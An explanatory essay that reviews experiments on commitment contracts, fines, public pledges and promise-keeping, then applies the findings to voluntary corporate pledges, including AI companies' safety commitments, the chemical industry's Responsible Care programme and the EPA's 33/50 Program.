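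Anderson, Horn and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Combined Financial Incentives and Deposit Contract Intervention for Smoking Cessation*, tried a way to raise the low take-up of deposits. They recruited 311 smokers covered by Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and divided them into four groups. Three groups received rewards for two months, and people in two of those could put their earnings into a deposit contract. Staking money they have only just earned may feel less like a loss to people. But if the four groups were equal in size, each had fewer than 80 people, so an effect of 4.2 points would mean about three extra quitters, too few for the trial to confirm or overturn Halpern and colleagues' estimate.

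### Do larger stakes work better?

The four experiments in which people risked their own money, or access to it, used very different stakes.

| Experiment | Stake | Take-up | Effect on everyone offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giné and colleagues | $11 on average, about 20% of a month's income | 11% | 3.4 to 5.7 points more likely to pass a nicotine test at 12 months |
| Ashraf and colleagues | Access to savings, with half of the accounts holding about $2 | 28% | $8 more saved after a year |
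| Halpern and colleagues | $150, or 3% of a month's income for a household on $60,000 a year | 13.7% | 4.2 points more likely to quit for six months |
| Royer and colleagues | $58 on average | 12.4% | About 6 points more likely to visit the gym in a given week |

We can't tell from these rows how much the size of the stake matters, because the trials differed in other ways too. The deposit in the American smoking trial was about 14 times larger in dollars than the average deposit in the Philippines, but much smaller as a share of income. The overall effects were similar, but the American smokers also stood to gain $650, and a collector visited the Filipino smokers every week.

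Comparisons within an experiment are also unreliable if people choose their own stakes. In the Philippines, clients who passed the six-month smoking test had about 1,080 pesos in their accounts, and those who failed had about 280. The larger balances may have helped people quit. But clients who went back to smoking also had good reason to stop making deposits, so their relapse may explain the small balances. Giné and colleagues warn against treating this pattern as causal, because they did not assign deposit sizes at random. The same caution applies to John's savings contracts. Royer and colleagues had too few contracts to analyse the amounts.

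To measure whether the size of a stake matters, researchers need to assign different stakes at random, and few have done so. Halpern and colleagues cite one early example, *Monetary contracts in weight control* (Jeffery and colleagues, 1983), a trial in which overweight men signed contracts worth $30, $150 or $300. Men with more at stake did not clearly lose more weight. However, the trial had only 89 participants, who were also attending a weight-loss programme, so it could have missed a real difference.

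Researchers have varied the size of rewards more often. In *Can Financial Incentives Help People Trying to Establish New Habits?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues studied 836 new members of a private gym. They offered some members $30, some $60 and some a $30 item for making at least nine visits in their first six weeks. The incentives had only a moderate effect on attendance during those weeks and none afterwards, even at $60.

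Other evidence suggests that size does matter for rewards. Etter (2012), in *Financial incentives for smoking cessation in low-income smokers*, planned a trial of large payments because earlier research suggested that modest ones were not very effective. Giné and colleagues describe one experiment in which modest bonuses helped American military veterans quit smoking only briefly, and another in which larger bonuses had lasting effects in a workplace. The workplace trial offered General Electric employees up to $750, and the quit rate rose from 5.0% to 14.7%. But the veterans and the General Electric employees differed in many ways besides the sums they were offered.

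For deposits, a larger stake may also put people off. If a smaller deposit doubled take-up in Halpern and colleagues' trial to 27.4% but halved the effect on each person who accepted, to 15.4 points, the effect on everyone offered it would still be 4.2 points. A smaller deposit would do more good overall only if take-up rose by a larger factor than the effect on each accepter fell. Halpern and colleagues called for trials of deposits below $150. In The Pharmaceutical Journal, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wanted to know "whether a smaller deposit might increase participation without reducing efficacy".

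The claim that small stakes are enough therefore rests mainly on experiments that compared one modest stake with no stake. These experiments give good reason to think that a modest stake can help some people quit smoking, save a little more or visit a gym. But none of them tested whether the same stake would still work if the task were much harder.

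## When do small stakes fail or do harm?

A stake that is too small can leave people worse off than no stake, because they break the plan anyway and then pay the penalty. This happened to more than half of the clients in John's savings experiment in the Philippines, who had designed their own contracts.

### A savings contract that most clients broke

John worked with 1st Valley Bank, a rural bank on Mindanao, and recruited 913 people, nearly all of them women, who had a large expense coming up, such as school fees or house repairs. Marketers helped most of them draw up a savings plan with a goal, a date and equal instalments, and gave them an ordinary savings account containing 100 pesos (about $2.40). They then offered a randomly chosen half an account that turned the plan into a contract. They offered a quarter a locked account like the one Ashraf and colleagues had tested, and the remaining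 quarter nothing more.

If a client with the instalment account fell three instalments behind, the bank closed the account, gave a penalty to charity and returned the rest. Clients chose their own penalty, which had to be at least 150 pesos, or 250 for goals above 2,500 pesos, and 80% chose the minimum. The minimum penalty was about 6% of the experiment's median goal of 2,400 pesos, which was slightly more than a week's household income.

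Of the people offered the instalment account, 27% opened one, and the offer raised average bank savings by 429 pesos (about $10) by the goal date, roughly four months later. The offer also made people 8 percentage points more likely to buy what they had planned without borrowing. The locked account raised savings by only 148 pesos, although 42% of people took it up.

Of the 114 clients who opened an instalment account, 63 defaulted, and most lost between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage. For 31 of them, the penalty emptied the account. John calculates that the 51 successful clients could have covered everyone's penalties and still come out ahead if finishing the plan was worth more than 223 pesos to each of them. That makes the account defensible as a policy, but nobody compensated the clients who lost money.

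### Were the penalties too low?

John's explanation is that many clients were partially naive about their self-control, so they chose penalties too weak to hold them to the plan. In her survey, people who showed present bias but reported little temptation were especially likely to open an account and then default. Among clients with present bias, those who reported more temptation chose higher penalties.

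The timing of the defaults is evidence against bad luck as their cause. If random illness or unemployment caused them, about the same share of the remaining savers should drop out each week. Instead, 31% of clients stopped right after the opening deposit, and the dropout rate then fell sharply. Participants' reports imply only about three emergencies per hundred weeks. A tropical storm hit the region in December 2012, but 41 of the 63 accounts were already in default.

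John also checked other explanations for the defaults. Defaulters had not overestimated their future income significantly more than successful clients had, and living further from the bank did not make default more likely. Pressure from the marketers may have contributed, but clients had a week to reconsider, and 45 of the 159 who signed never paid the opening deposit.

Family conflict is harder to dismiss as a cause of default. Clients with little say over household spending were more likely to default but no less likely to open an account, so some may have learned of their relatives' objections only after opening one. Those clients would also have made a bad forecast, but about their families, and a larger penalty might have cost them more without preventing the default.

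The evidence for present bias is fairly weak. Only 22% of defaulters showed it in the survey, compared with 17% of all participants. The survey may have missed many cases, since over a third of people chose the earlier payment every time. Because clients chose their own penalties, the experiment cannot show that larger ones would have prevented the defaults. Many clients probably misjudged something about their future, but it is less certain that they misjudged their own self-control.

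Many defaulters seem to have learned from the experience. When the bank let clients order a second contract, 71% of those who had defaulted on the first declined, compared with 35% of those who had completed it.

A different design might have prevented some of the losses. In a study by Kaur and colleagues, data-entry workers risked half a day's pay and met about 97% of the targets they set themselves. John points out that the employer fixed the stakes at a high level, while the workers chose cautious targets. Her own clients could choose a weak penalty for a demanding plan.

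### Does signing show self-knowledge?

Economists often treat signing a commitment contract as a sign that people know they have a self-control problem, because the contract can only cost them money. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Who Chooses Commitment?* with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Offered a choice between a guaranteed $80 and $80 only if they visited at least 12 times in four weeks, 49% of members chose the conditional payment. When the condition was visiting 11 times or fewer, about three in ten still chose the conditional payment, including nearly half of those who had just chosen the 12-visit condition.

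Wanting to exercise more cannot explain both choices. Only 3.5% of members failed an attention check, so few seem to have been careless. Carrera and colleagues suggest that people misjudge complicated offers, feel pressure to say yes or assume that an offer must be worth having.

Random mistakes can make a contract look more popular than it is. Suppose 5% of people want a contract and everybody has a 10% chance of choosing wrongly. Then 14% of people sign, including 9.5% who sign by mistake. Take-up in the two smoking trials was no higher than 14%, though people probably make fewer mistakes when they have to hand over their own money.

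In the gym experiment, members without any incentive predicted 11.5 visits on average and made 7.2. Carrera and colleagues estimated an average β of 0.55, but members behaved as if they expected it to be 0.84. The researchers showed some members their attendance records and told them that earlier participants had overestimated by about one visit a week. These members then made more realistic forecasts and became less likely to sign up for more visits.

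When the researchers assigned the contract's 12-visit condition at random, it added about 3.5 gym visits among members who had wanted the contract and 4.0 among those who had not, so the people who chose it were not the ones it helped most. Of those who chose it, 35% missed the target. Carrera and colleagues estimate that choosing it left people about $19 worse off on average, even after counting the health benefits. That estimate depends on their model and on judging people by their long-run preferences. According to FORRT's *Who Chooses Commitment?*, an entry in a database of replications, a 2024 reanalysis by Brodeur confirmed the main results, but this does not show that they hold at other gyms.

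Voluntary contracts can also miss people who would benefit. McIntosh, Meza and colleagues (2023) studied nearly 5,000 pawnshop customers in Mexico City in *The controlled choice design and private paternalism in pawnshop borrowing*. Some could choose a loan with monthly instalments and a 2% fee on late ones, and only 11% did. Others were given the same terms with no choice. Their borrowing costs fell by 22%, and they were 6.6 percentage points less likely to lose the jewellery they had pawned.

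McIntosh and colleagues estimate that customers who would have declined the contract also benefited, and they found no sign that those who chose it gained more. Among the customers who declined, those with the most to gain were the most overconfident about repaying. The contract changed the payment schedule as well as adding a tiny late fee, so the fee may not explain much of the benefit.

### When a fine becomes a price

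A small penalty can even make the behaviour it penalises more common. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who arrived at least ten minutes late. The fine was less than a babysitter's hourly pay of 15 to 20 shekels.

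The six fined centres averaged 8 late pick-ups a week before the fine, about 16 while it was in force and 19 in the four weeks after it ended. The other four centres averaged 10, 9 and 8 over the same periods. Ten centres is a small sample, but lateness rose more at every fined centre than at any of the others. If the fine had made no difference, choosing at random which six centres to fine would produce that pattern once in 210 times.

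Parents paid the fine with their monthly bill, which would have made it a weaker deterrent for anyone with present bias. But a weak deterrent should still reduce lateness slightly or leave it unchanged. Lateness increased, so the fine must have weakened some other reason to be on time.

Before the fine, parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting. Suppose the guilt deterred them as much as losing 20 shekels would. Adding a fine of 10 shekels should raise the total deterrent to the equivalent of 30. But if parents come to see the fine as the price of extra childcare, the guilt disappears and only the 10 shekels deter them. When the fine ends, neither deterrent remains unless the guilt returns.

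Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that the fine changed what parents believed about the consequences of lateness. The original contract gave a closing time but no penalty for lateness, so parents may have feared that the centre would eventually expel a child who was often collected late. They may have inferred from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that would happen, and cancelling it did not bring back the old fear. If this is right, the centres could have kept the fine and added a serious penalty for repeated lateness. If guilt was the main deterrent instead, they might have done better to appeal to parents' consideration for the teachers.

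Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment at ten centres, with changes suggested by the economist Ariel Rubinstein. Lateness rose again under the fine, and this time rose significantly further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before. *Don't pay the highly motivated too much* (2023) starts from the prediction that payments are more likely to displace people's own motivation when it is high. The day-care result fits this prediction poorly if frequent lateness was a sign of low motivation, but the families who were often late may have had the most use for extra childcare.

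A later replication, *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2019), found the opposite result. It described a similar situation to people in an online survey and asked how they would behave. The fine reduced the lateness they expected and did not make them less concerned about the morality of being late. But people can be bad at predicting their own behaviour, as the gym members were, so the survey is weak evidence against two field experiments. It does suggest that the effect may depend on the setting.

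Small rewards can have a similar effect. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, gave students in Haifa 60 shekels to take an IQ test, and offered some of them an extra 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. Students offered 0.1 shekels did worse than those offered nothing extra, while those offered 1 or 3 did best. According to an analysis quoted by Decision Science News, the median student got 24 answers right when offered 0.1 shekels and 37 when offered 1 shekel. But scores within the same pay group differed by as much as 34 answers, so pay explained only part of the variation.

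The two economists also studied 180 pupils who collected charitable donations door to door. Zviran's *Pay Enough or Don't Pay At All*, a consultancy's summary, reports that paying the pupils reduced their performance, though higher pay worked better than lower pay.

Parents and students did not choose these payments to control themselves, so none of the payments was a commitment device. People could still treat a self-imposed penalty as a price if paying it eased their conscience. John's penalties went to charity, which might have made defaulting feel like a good deed, but clients' attitudes to charity did not predict who defaulted. A company might likewise treat a small legal fine as a cost of doing business.

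### Binding oneself without losing flexibility

Sometimes breaking a plan is the right decision. Take the earlier task with a later benefit of 15 and a β of 0.6, but suppose the effort required is uncertain. Judged in advance, the task is worth doing if the effort turns out to be less than 15. On the day, the person does it only if the effort is less than 9 plus the penalty. With a penalty of 1.1, she gives up whenever the effort exceeds 10.1, even if the task is still worth doing. With a penalty of 100, she does the task even if it takes 50 units of effort, which is more than it is worth.

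A penalty of 6 would make her give up exactly when her earlier self would have agreed. But she would still lose 6 each time she gave up for a good reason, so she might prefer a smaller penalty or none.

This problem is worst for the people who need the most help. In the original example, with an effort of 10, someone with a β of 0.3 needs a penalty of more than 5.5. If illness has an even chance of preventing her from doing the task, she loses 0.3 on average with a penalty of 5.6. With the same risk of illness, someone with a β of 0.6 needs a penalty of only 1.1 and gains about 2 on average. People who know that their present bias is severe may therefore sensibly refuse to commit.

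Carrera and colleagues show that even moderate uncertainty can make penalties unattractive. In one of their examples, the cost of a task is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and it exceeds the benefit at least a fifth of the time. In that case, nobody who expects to have a β of 0.8 or more should want a penalty of any size.

An exception for emergencies can reduce the risk. Clients in John's experiment could withdraw their savings without a penalty after a medical emergency, a death in the family, a move out of the area or a natural disaster, though none did. They could also fall two instalments behind without defaulting. Emergency exceptions work only if somebody can tell a real emergency from an excuse. If the person who made the promise is the sole judge, she can excuse herself whenever keeping it becomes unpleasant.

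John also suggests penalties that grow with the size of the lapse. Such a penalty can move people part of the way towards their goal even if it is too weak to get them all the way. The clients in John's savings study, by contrast, lost the whole penalty once they fell three instalments behind.

### How to tell the causes apart

These causes can overlap, since people who misjudge their temptation often choose too small a stake. The following signs help to distinguish them, whether a person or a company made the promise:

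- If the stake is too small, people keep the promise when it is cheap and break it when it is expensive. Similar people with more to lose keep it.
- If people misjudged their temptation, they were confident at the start despite a poor record, and they broke the promise without any new event to explain it.
- If a penalty has become a price, breaches increase after its introduction and people pay it without trying to improve. Removing it does not restore the old behaviour.
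- If people needed no help, they keep the promise but behave much as they did before, and much like similar people who promised nothing.
- If circumstances really changed, outsiders can identify and date the event that came before the breach. It would also justify a new plan to somebody who gained nothing from abandoning the old one.

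## Does the fear of losing reputation work as well as the fear of losing money?

Existing experiments do not show whether a threat to reputation changes behaviour as much as a threat to money. In the closest studies, people make a promise publicly, make one with a referee, or say which penalties they would accept. None of these studies compares people who risk a fine for breaking a promise with people who risk a comparable loss of reputation for breaking the same promise. That comparison would need a way to match the two penalties, because a large embarrassment will usually outweigh a small fine.

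### Making a promise public

People seem more willing to put money at risk when somebody they know can see them. Exley and Naecker (2017), in *Observability Increases the Demand for Commitment Devices*, worked with a public service centre at Stanford University, where many students signed up for free workshops and then did not come. They offered students a $15 gift card for attending and let them choose how much of it to give up if they stayed away. Some students chose in private. Others knew that the staff member who oversaw the workshops, and knew most of the students personally, would see the amount.

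Of the 29 students who chose their stake in private, 41% risked some money, compared with 65% of the 31 who chose in public. The average stake was $5.17 in the private group and $8.87 in the public group. Attendance hardly differed. It was 52% in the private group, 58% in the public group, and 55% among 20 students who received the $15 whether or not they came. With groups this small, attendance would have had to differ by about 25 percentage points to be clearly distinguishable from chance, so the experiment could have missed a useful effect.

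The staff member recorded attendance in every group, so absences were equally visible whether or not the stake was public. Exley and Naecker suggest that students with a public choice wanted to show the centre that they valued the workshop. Students who later explained their absence mentioned illness, forgetfulness or other work. A student who expected such problems could still look serious by staking $15. Exley and Naecker write that people may want a commitment device for this purpose "even if they fully intend not to follow-through". A company can likewise win approval when it signs a safety pledge, whether or not it later keeps the pledge.

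Public promises sometimes change what people do. NAAEE, an association of environmental educators, summarises a study of 418 pupils in Lisbon in *Environmental Education and Commitments Can Improve Teenagers' Conservation Behavior*. About a third of the pupils signed a public pledge to save water and energy at home for a month, a third signed a private pledge and a third signed nothing. Meter readings reported in NAAEE's *Impact of Commitment on Environmental Education Outcomes with Teens* showed that pupils who signed in public saved more water than the others, but only if they were also taking part in environmental projects at school. Perhaps a pledge does little for people who do not know how to keep it, though a result found in only one part of a sample may also be chance.

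An audience may also help simply by giving people regular information about their progress. Exley and Naecker describe a savings experiment in which Kast, Meier and Pomeranz found that people saved more after announcing their goals to peers, and that feedback without peers watching worked about as well.

### Adding a referee

In *The Effects of a Commitment Device on Health Outcomes*, Savani (2018) tested whether a referee would help 364 clients of a British weight-loss website, who paid about £5 a month. She asked 118 of them to name a friend or relative as a "coach", whom she would contact after four weeks to check the client's progress. Another 101 received a refund of one month's fee, and 145 carried on as usual.

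The coaches seem to have hindered weight loss. After 12 weeks, clients who carried on as usual had lost 2.2% of their weight on average, while those in the coach group had lost 1.1%. Adjusting for starting weight and other differences, Savani estimated that being asked to name a coach left clients 1.5 kg heavier than the comparison group. Only 41% named one, and she estimated that doing so left them 4.4 kg heavier.

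The larger figure, 4.4 kg, is hard to believe. Clients in the comparison group lost less than 2 kg on average, so an effect that size would turn a typical loss into a gain of more than 2 kg. Clients also reported their own weights, and 55% gave no usable reading at 12 weeks. Savani's statistical checks for missing data still pointed to harm, but they cannot replace the missing readings.

Savani had reason to expect the opposite result. She describes an earlier study in which Nyer and Dellande found that people lost more weight when they posted their goals on a public noticeboard at a gym. The coaches in her own study may have paid less attention than the noticeboard's readers. Just over half said they had been actively involved, and three did not know that anybody had named them as a coach. Almost half of the active coaches were unsure whether their client had met the target, so those clients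 had little reputation at stake.

Weak supervision could explain why the coaches did not help, but not why clients did worse. Savani speculates that the cause was "commitment overload", in which extra pressure discouraged people already attempting something difficult. Some clients disliked the arrangement. Of those who refused to name a coach, 29% did not want to share their goal with anyone.

In *Can Commitment Devices Boost Self-Monitoring on a Weight Loss Website?*, Savani refunded some clients' website fees to test whether paying was itself a financial commitment. The refund made no clear difference to weight loss, but refunded clients used the site's monitoring tools 25% more than the comparison group and 32% more than the coach group. Clients could not lose the fee by failing to lose weight, so the trial does not compare a fine with a loss of reputation.

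In her second trial, reported in *Can commitment contracts boost participation in public health programmes?*, Savani removed the referee. She studied 197 people on a free 11-week weight-loss course in London and gave 97 of them a card on which they signed a contract with themselves. She advised them to keep the card where they would see it on most days. They could show it to friends and family, but she asked them not to discuss it with others on the course.

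People with a contract were more likely to complete the course than those without one (77% versus 69%) and attended more of their sessions (71% versus 67%). Chance could easily have produced the 8-point gap in completion, but after adjusting for differences between participants, Savani estimated a statistically significant effect of 14 points. The adjusted effect on attendance was about 7.5 points, but whether it was statistically significant depended on which adjustments she made.

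The contract seemed to help mainly people who had missed the introductory class, where tutors encouraged everybody to stay to the end. Their attendance was 71% with a contract and just over 50% without one. The contract made little difference for people who had been to the class. A written promise may therefore substitute for other encouragement, although these groups were small. Savani was unsure whether the contract also helped people lose weight, which is harder than turning up to a class.

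Without such support, promises to oneself often fail. Bryan and colleagues cite a study of 3,000 people who made New Year's resolutions in 2007. About half were confident they would succeed, and 12% did.

### Which penalties will people accept?

A threat to reputation can put people off signing, just as a deposit can. In *Demand for Commitment in Credit and Saving Contracts*, Afzal, d'Adda and colleagues (2024) offered loans and savings plans with regular instalments to nearly 3,200 current and former microfinance clients in Pakistan. They randomly added different terms to some offers, including a penalty for missing an instalment, reminders to the client and reminders to the client's family.

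About 30% of clients accepted a loan and 8% accepted a savings plan. Extra commitment terms made the loans less popular, especially when a penalty came with reminders to the family. The savings plans were about equally popular with and without the extra terms. But clients with poor financial discipline liked a penalty on a savings plan if it came with reminders to themselves. Afzal and colleagues think these clients wanted the discipline but worried about losing money if they forgot an instalment.

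These results show which contracts people want, but not whether a relative's disapproval or a fine does more to make people pay on time. To find that out, researchers would need to assign the terms after people had agreed to the loan, so that the same kind of client faced each penalty.

Lesser, Thompson and Luft (2018) made a more direct comparison in *Association between Monetary Deposits and Weight Loss in Online Commitment Contracts*. They studied 3,857 people who had signed weight-loss contracts on a commercial website, some with a deposit and some without. But people chose whether to put money down, which raises the same selection problem as in the deposit trials.

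The broadest evidence that promises work without money comes from research on the environment. *Commitment and Behavior Change* (Lokhorst, Werner and colleagues, 2013) combined the results of studies in which people committed to behaviour such as saving energy. It concluded that commitments change behaviour in both the short and long term, especially compared with doing nothing. Their advantage over other ways of changing behaviour is presumably smaller. The paper could not establish why commitments work, so its results do not show how much people cared about what others would think.

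### Why do people keep their word?

Reputation cannot be the only reason people keep promises, because they often keep promises that nobody can check. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) showed this with a game between anonymous partners. The first player decided whether to trust the second. If she did not, both received $5. If she did, the second player could either take $14 and leave her with nothing, or roll a die, which gave the second player $10 and the first player a five-in-six chance of $12.

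A first player who ended up with nothing could not tell whether her partner had refused to roll the die or had rolled an unlucky number. Even so, when second players could send a message before the game, the share who rolled rose from under half to about two-thirds. Many used the message to promise that they would roll, although breaking the promise carried no penalty.

Charness and Dufwenberg explained this by guilt, arguing that a promise raises the other person's expectations and that people dislike disappointing somebody who is counting on them. In their experiment, players who rolled tended to believe that their partners expected it. But somebody who already intends to roll may assume that her partner expects it. The rival account is that people dislike breaking their word, whatever the other person expects.

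*Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) describes an experiment that separates the wish to keep one's word from the wish not to disappoint others. Pairs of players exchanged messages, and Vanberg then gave some of them new partners. Only the player who had to decide whether to act as promised knew about the switch, and that player could see what someone else had promised the new partner. The new partner still expected the promise to be kept, so breaking it would disappoint them as much as if the deciding player had made it.

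About three-quarters of players who had promised to roll did so for their original partner. After a switch, only a little over half rolled for a new partner who had received the same promise from another player. If people wanted only to avoid disappointing others, the two rates should have been the same. The gap favours the view that people dislike breaking their own word, although guilt could still explain it if people feel guilty mainly about hopes they raised themselves.

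Either way, the result is discouraging for promises that outlast the people who made them. A new chief executive may inherit a safety pledge that outsiders still rely on but that she did not make herself. Vanberg's players risked only a few dollars, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a company should ask new leaders to renew its promises in their own names.

Loyalty within a company can also weaken a promise to outsiders. *Committed Dishonesty*, a meta-analysis of experiments, found that people became slightly more honest after committing to a norm, for example by signing an oath, and slightly more dishonest when they felt committed to other people. Employees who are loyal to their colleagues might therefore help hide a breach.

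### When is a reputation really at stake?

The players in these games could not lose their reputations, because nobody would recognise them afterwards. A company can suffer for a broken promise, but only under four conditions:

- The breach is visible to somebody who matters to the company.
- It is unambiguous, so that those who see it agree that the company broke its promise.
- The audience still remembers it when they next deal with the company.
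- The audience can withhold something valuable, such as their business, their labour or political support.

The earlier rule for the smallest effective penalty can take account of these conditions. Let s be the chance that the audience sees the breach, a the chance that they then agree it is one, and m the chance that they remember it when it matters. V is the value of what they would withhold. Leaving out ordinary patience (δ), the threat changes the decision if:

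β × s × a × m × V > C − βB

C is still the cost of keeping the promise today, and B is the later benefit. In the original example, β was 0.6 and the shortfall on the right-hand side was 1. If s, a and m are each 80%, V must be more than about 3.3. If each is 50%, V must be more than 13. If any of them is zero, V has no effect, however large it is.

Many of Savani's coaches did not know whether their client had met the target, which shows how easily the first condition can fail. At Stanford, anyone could tell whether a student had attended, but the staff member probably had little to withhold from a student who had not.

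AI pledges are most likely to fail the second condition, because a company often has to judge for itself whether its model has crossed a capability threshold. Critics may suspect that the company broke its promise but be unable to show it. Employees are likely to see a breach first and can resign over it. Customers may never hear of it, and those who do have little power if no rival offers a safer product.

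### How does a damaged reputation differ from a fine?

A smoker who signs a deposit contract knows how much money she will lose if she fails, but a company cannot know in advance how much a broken promise will hurt its reputation, because that depends on how other people react. Executives who are confident they can explain a breach may expect little damage and break a promise they would have kept if they had foreseen the reaction. The savers in John's study made a similar mistake when they chose penalties too weak to hold them to their plans.

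The uncertainty of reputational loss might also make it a deterrent in some cases where a small fixed fine would not be. The parents in Haifa could treat the fine for lateness as a price because they knew exactly what it was, and paying it settled the matter. A company cannot know in advance how much breaking a promise will damage its reputation, or settle the matter by paying a set amount, and a more serious breach may bring a stronger reaction.

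A company can also limit the damage to its reputation by justifying a change to its pledge. It can say that the old rule was a mistake or that new evidence has made it unnecessary, whereas the smokers in the Philippines lost their money if they failed a urine test, whatever they said. Sometimes the company's explanation will be true, and outsiders should then forgive the change. But they may also forgive a company that merely explains itself well, so the damage depends partly on how persuasive the company is.

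Finally, reputational damage may fall hardest on the companies that promised most. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models without adequate safeguards, after one had promised to pause and the other had promised nothing. A fine would cost them both the same, but critics can accuse only the first of breaking its word. Anthropic took on this risk when it published its pause promise in 2023. If the public punishes companies more for breaking a promise than for never making one, a cautious company may promise very little or word its promises too vaguely for anyone to prove a breach.

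## Do companies in other industries keep voluntary pledges?

In the best-documented voluntary programmes, most companies met their own targets. It is much harder to show that they did so because of their pledges, and several studies that tried found no effect on pollution.

### Would a stake work on a company as it does on a person?

Smokers and savers who sign a contract mostly want to do what they have promised, and they will enjoy the benefit themselves. A small penalty can therefore be enough to stop them from breaking the promise when they are tempted. A company that promises to pollute less pays for the change, while much of the benefit goes to people who live near its plants. The task in the earlier example had a cost of 10 and a later benefit of 15. If a company received only a fifth of that benefit, the shortfall would be at least 7 even if its managers had no present bias, so a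 penalty of 1.1 would not change their decision.

Breaking a promise may also harm the company less than it harms its competitors. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that failed self-regulation often harms a whole industry.

Companies also have many decision-makers. The chief executive who signs a pledge does not run the plant that has to cut its emissions. Her successor may also feel less bound by the pledge, as Vanberg's experiment with switched partners suggests. Executives who want to keep an expensive promise have to justify the cost to investors. If they break it and there is a fine, the company pays it rather than the executives themselves.

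Still, some of the reasoning about individuals may apply to companies. Managers may discount the future heavily if their bonuses depend on this year's results or they expect to leave before the benefits arrive. A deadline can make a company assign people and money to work it would otherwise keep postponing. Employees who joined because of a promise may leave if the company breaks it.

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) cites research linking missed earnings targets to falling share prices, smaller bonuses for chief executives and a higher chance that they lose their jobs. Few voluntary pledges carry penalties like these.

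### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The main trade association of American chemical manufacturers started Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. The association required all its members to adopt more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own pollution targets and assessed its own progress. The association could expel a member but had never done so for breaking the code.

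*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions data that American factories must report to the government. It weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each of 3,606 plants with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members.

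Members were different from the start, so the programme may not have caused their slower progress. For example, dirty plants might be unusually hard to clean up. King and Lenox adjusted for the companies' size, public visibility and existing pollution, but they could not measure every difference, so they also compared each company with itself over time. This removes any difference that stays constant. The effect of membership was then too small to distinguish from zero, but this comparison relies on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did.

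Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried another way to deal with selection, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for influences that made a company more likely to join but did not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. In an earlier draft, they give the example of Dow Chemical. Pressure from regulators in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join Responsible Care, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme even though nobody had pressured that plant.

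With this method, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. Plants in the study cut their pollution by about 4% a year on average, so the difference equals nearly four years of cuts. The estimate would be wrong if pressure in New Jersey affected plants in Louisiana in some other way. For example, if Dow responded by moving its dirtiest production south, the programme would look worse than it was.

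A company might pollute more after joining the programme if membership protects it from criticism. King and Lenox suggest that a shared code makes it harder for outsiders to tell clean companies from dirty ones. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to other chemical companies after the industry had set up a self-regulatory body. The programme may therefore have improved the industry's reputation without reducing its members' pollution.

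Responsible Care seems to have done more to prevent accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* that it prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, a reduction of roughly 15% from the same baseline. Accidents are hard to hide and can be very expensive for the company, which may be why members took the safety rules more seriously than the pollution rules.

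### What did outside audits change?

In 2002, the association announced that its members would need certification from outside auditors. It launched the system in 2005 and gave every member until the end of 2007 to complete an audit. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no detectable effect on emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

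Both studies compared the change among members with the change among non-members over the same years, which removes the effect of any constant difference between the two groups. Both also adjusted for the fact that companies chose whether to join.

One likely reason for the disappointing result is that companies could pass the audits without reaching any particular level of pollution. In an earlier draft, Vidovic and colleagues (2013) explain that a company only had to show it had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals. They also report that the two most systematic studies of ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard with similar audits, found that certified plants reduced pollution more than others. Such audits may therefore have helped in some settings, or those studies may not have fully corrected for selection.

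The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still uses outside audits. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports nearly 1,200 audited facilities and a 6% drop in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017. Without a comparison with non-members, the drop is weak evidence that the programme works.

### A programme that met its target early

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had more success with its 33/50 Program. In February 1991, it began asking companies to help cut national emissions of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Companies chose their own goals and deadlines and could drop out without penalty. The EPA offered them publicity and certificates.

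Only 13% of eligible companies joined the programme, but they had produced more than 60% of the emissions. EPA's final record of the programme (1999) reports that the country reached the 50% target in 1994, a year early. Of the 779 companies whose pledges EPA could measure against 1988 levels, 593 (76%) kept them. By 1995, participants had cut their emissions by 64% and non-participants by 40%.

It is disputed how much of this the programme caused. *Toxic Substances* (1994), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that about 40% of the reductions reported up to 1992 happened before the programme began. Non-participants accounted for about 26% of the reductions. The United States was also phasing out two of the 17 chemicals under the Montreal Protocol, an international agreement to protect the ozone layer.

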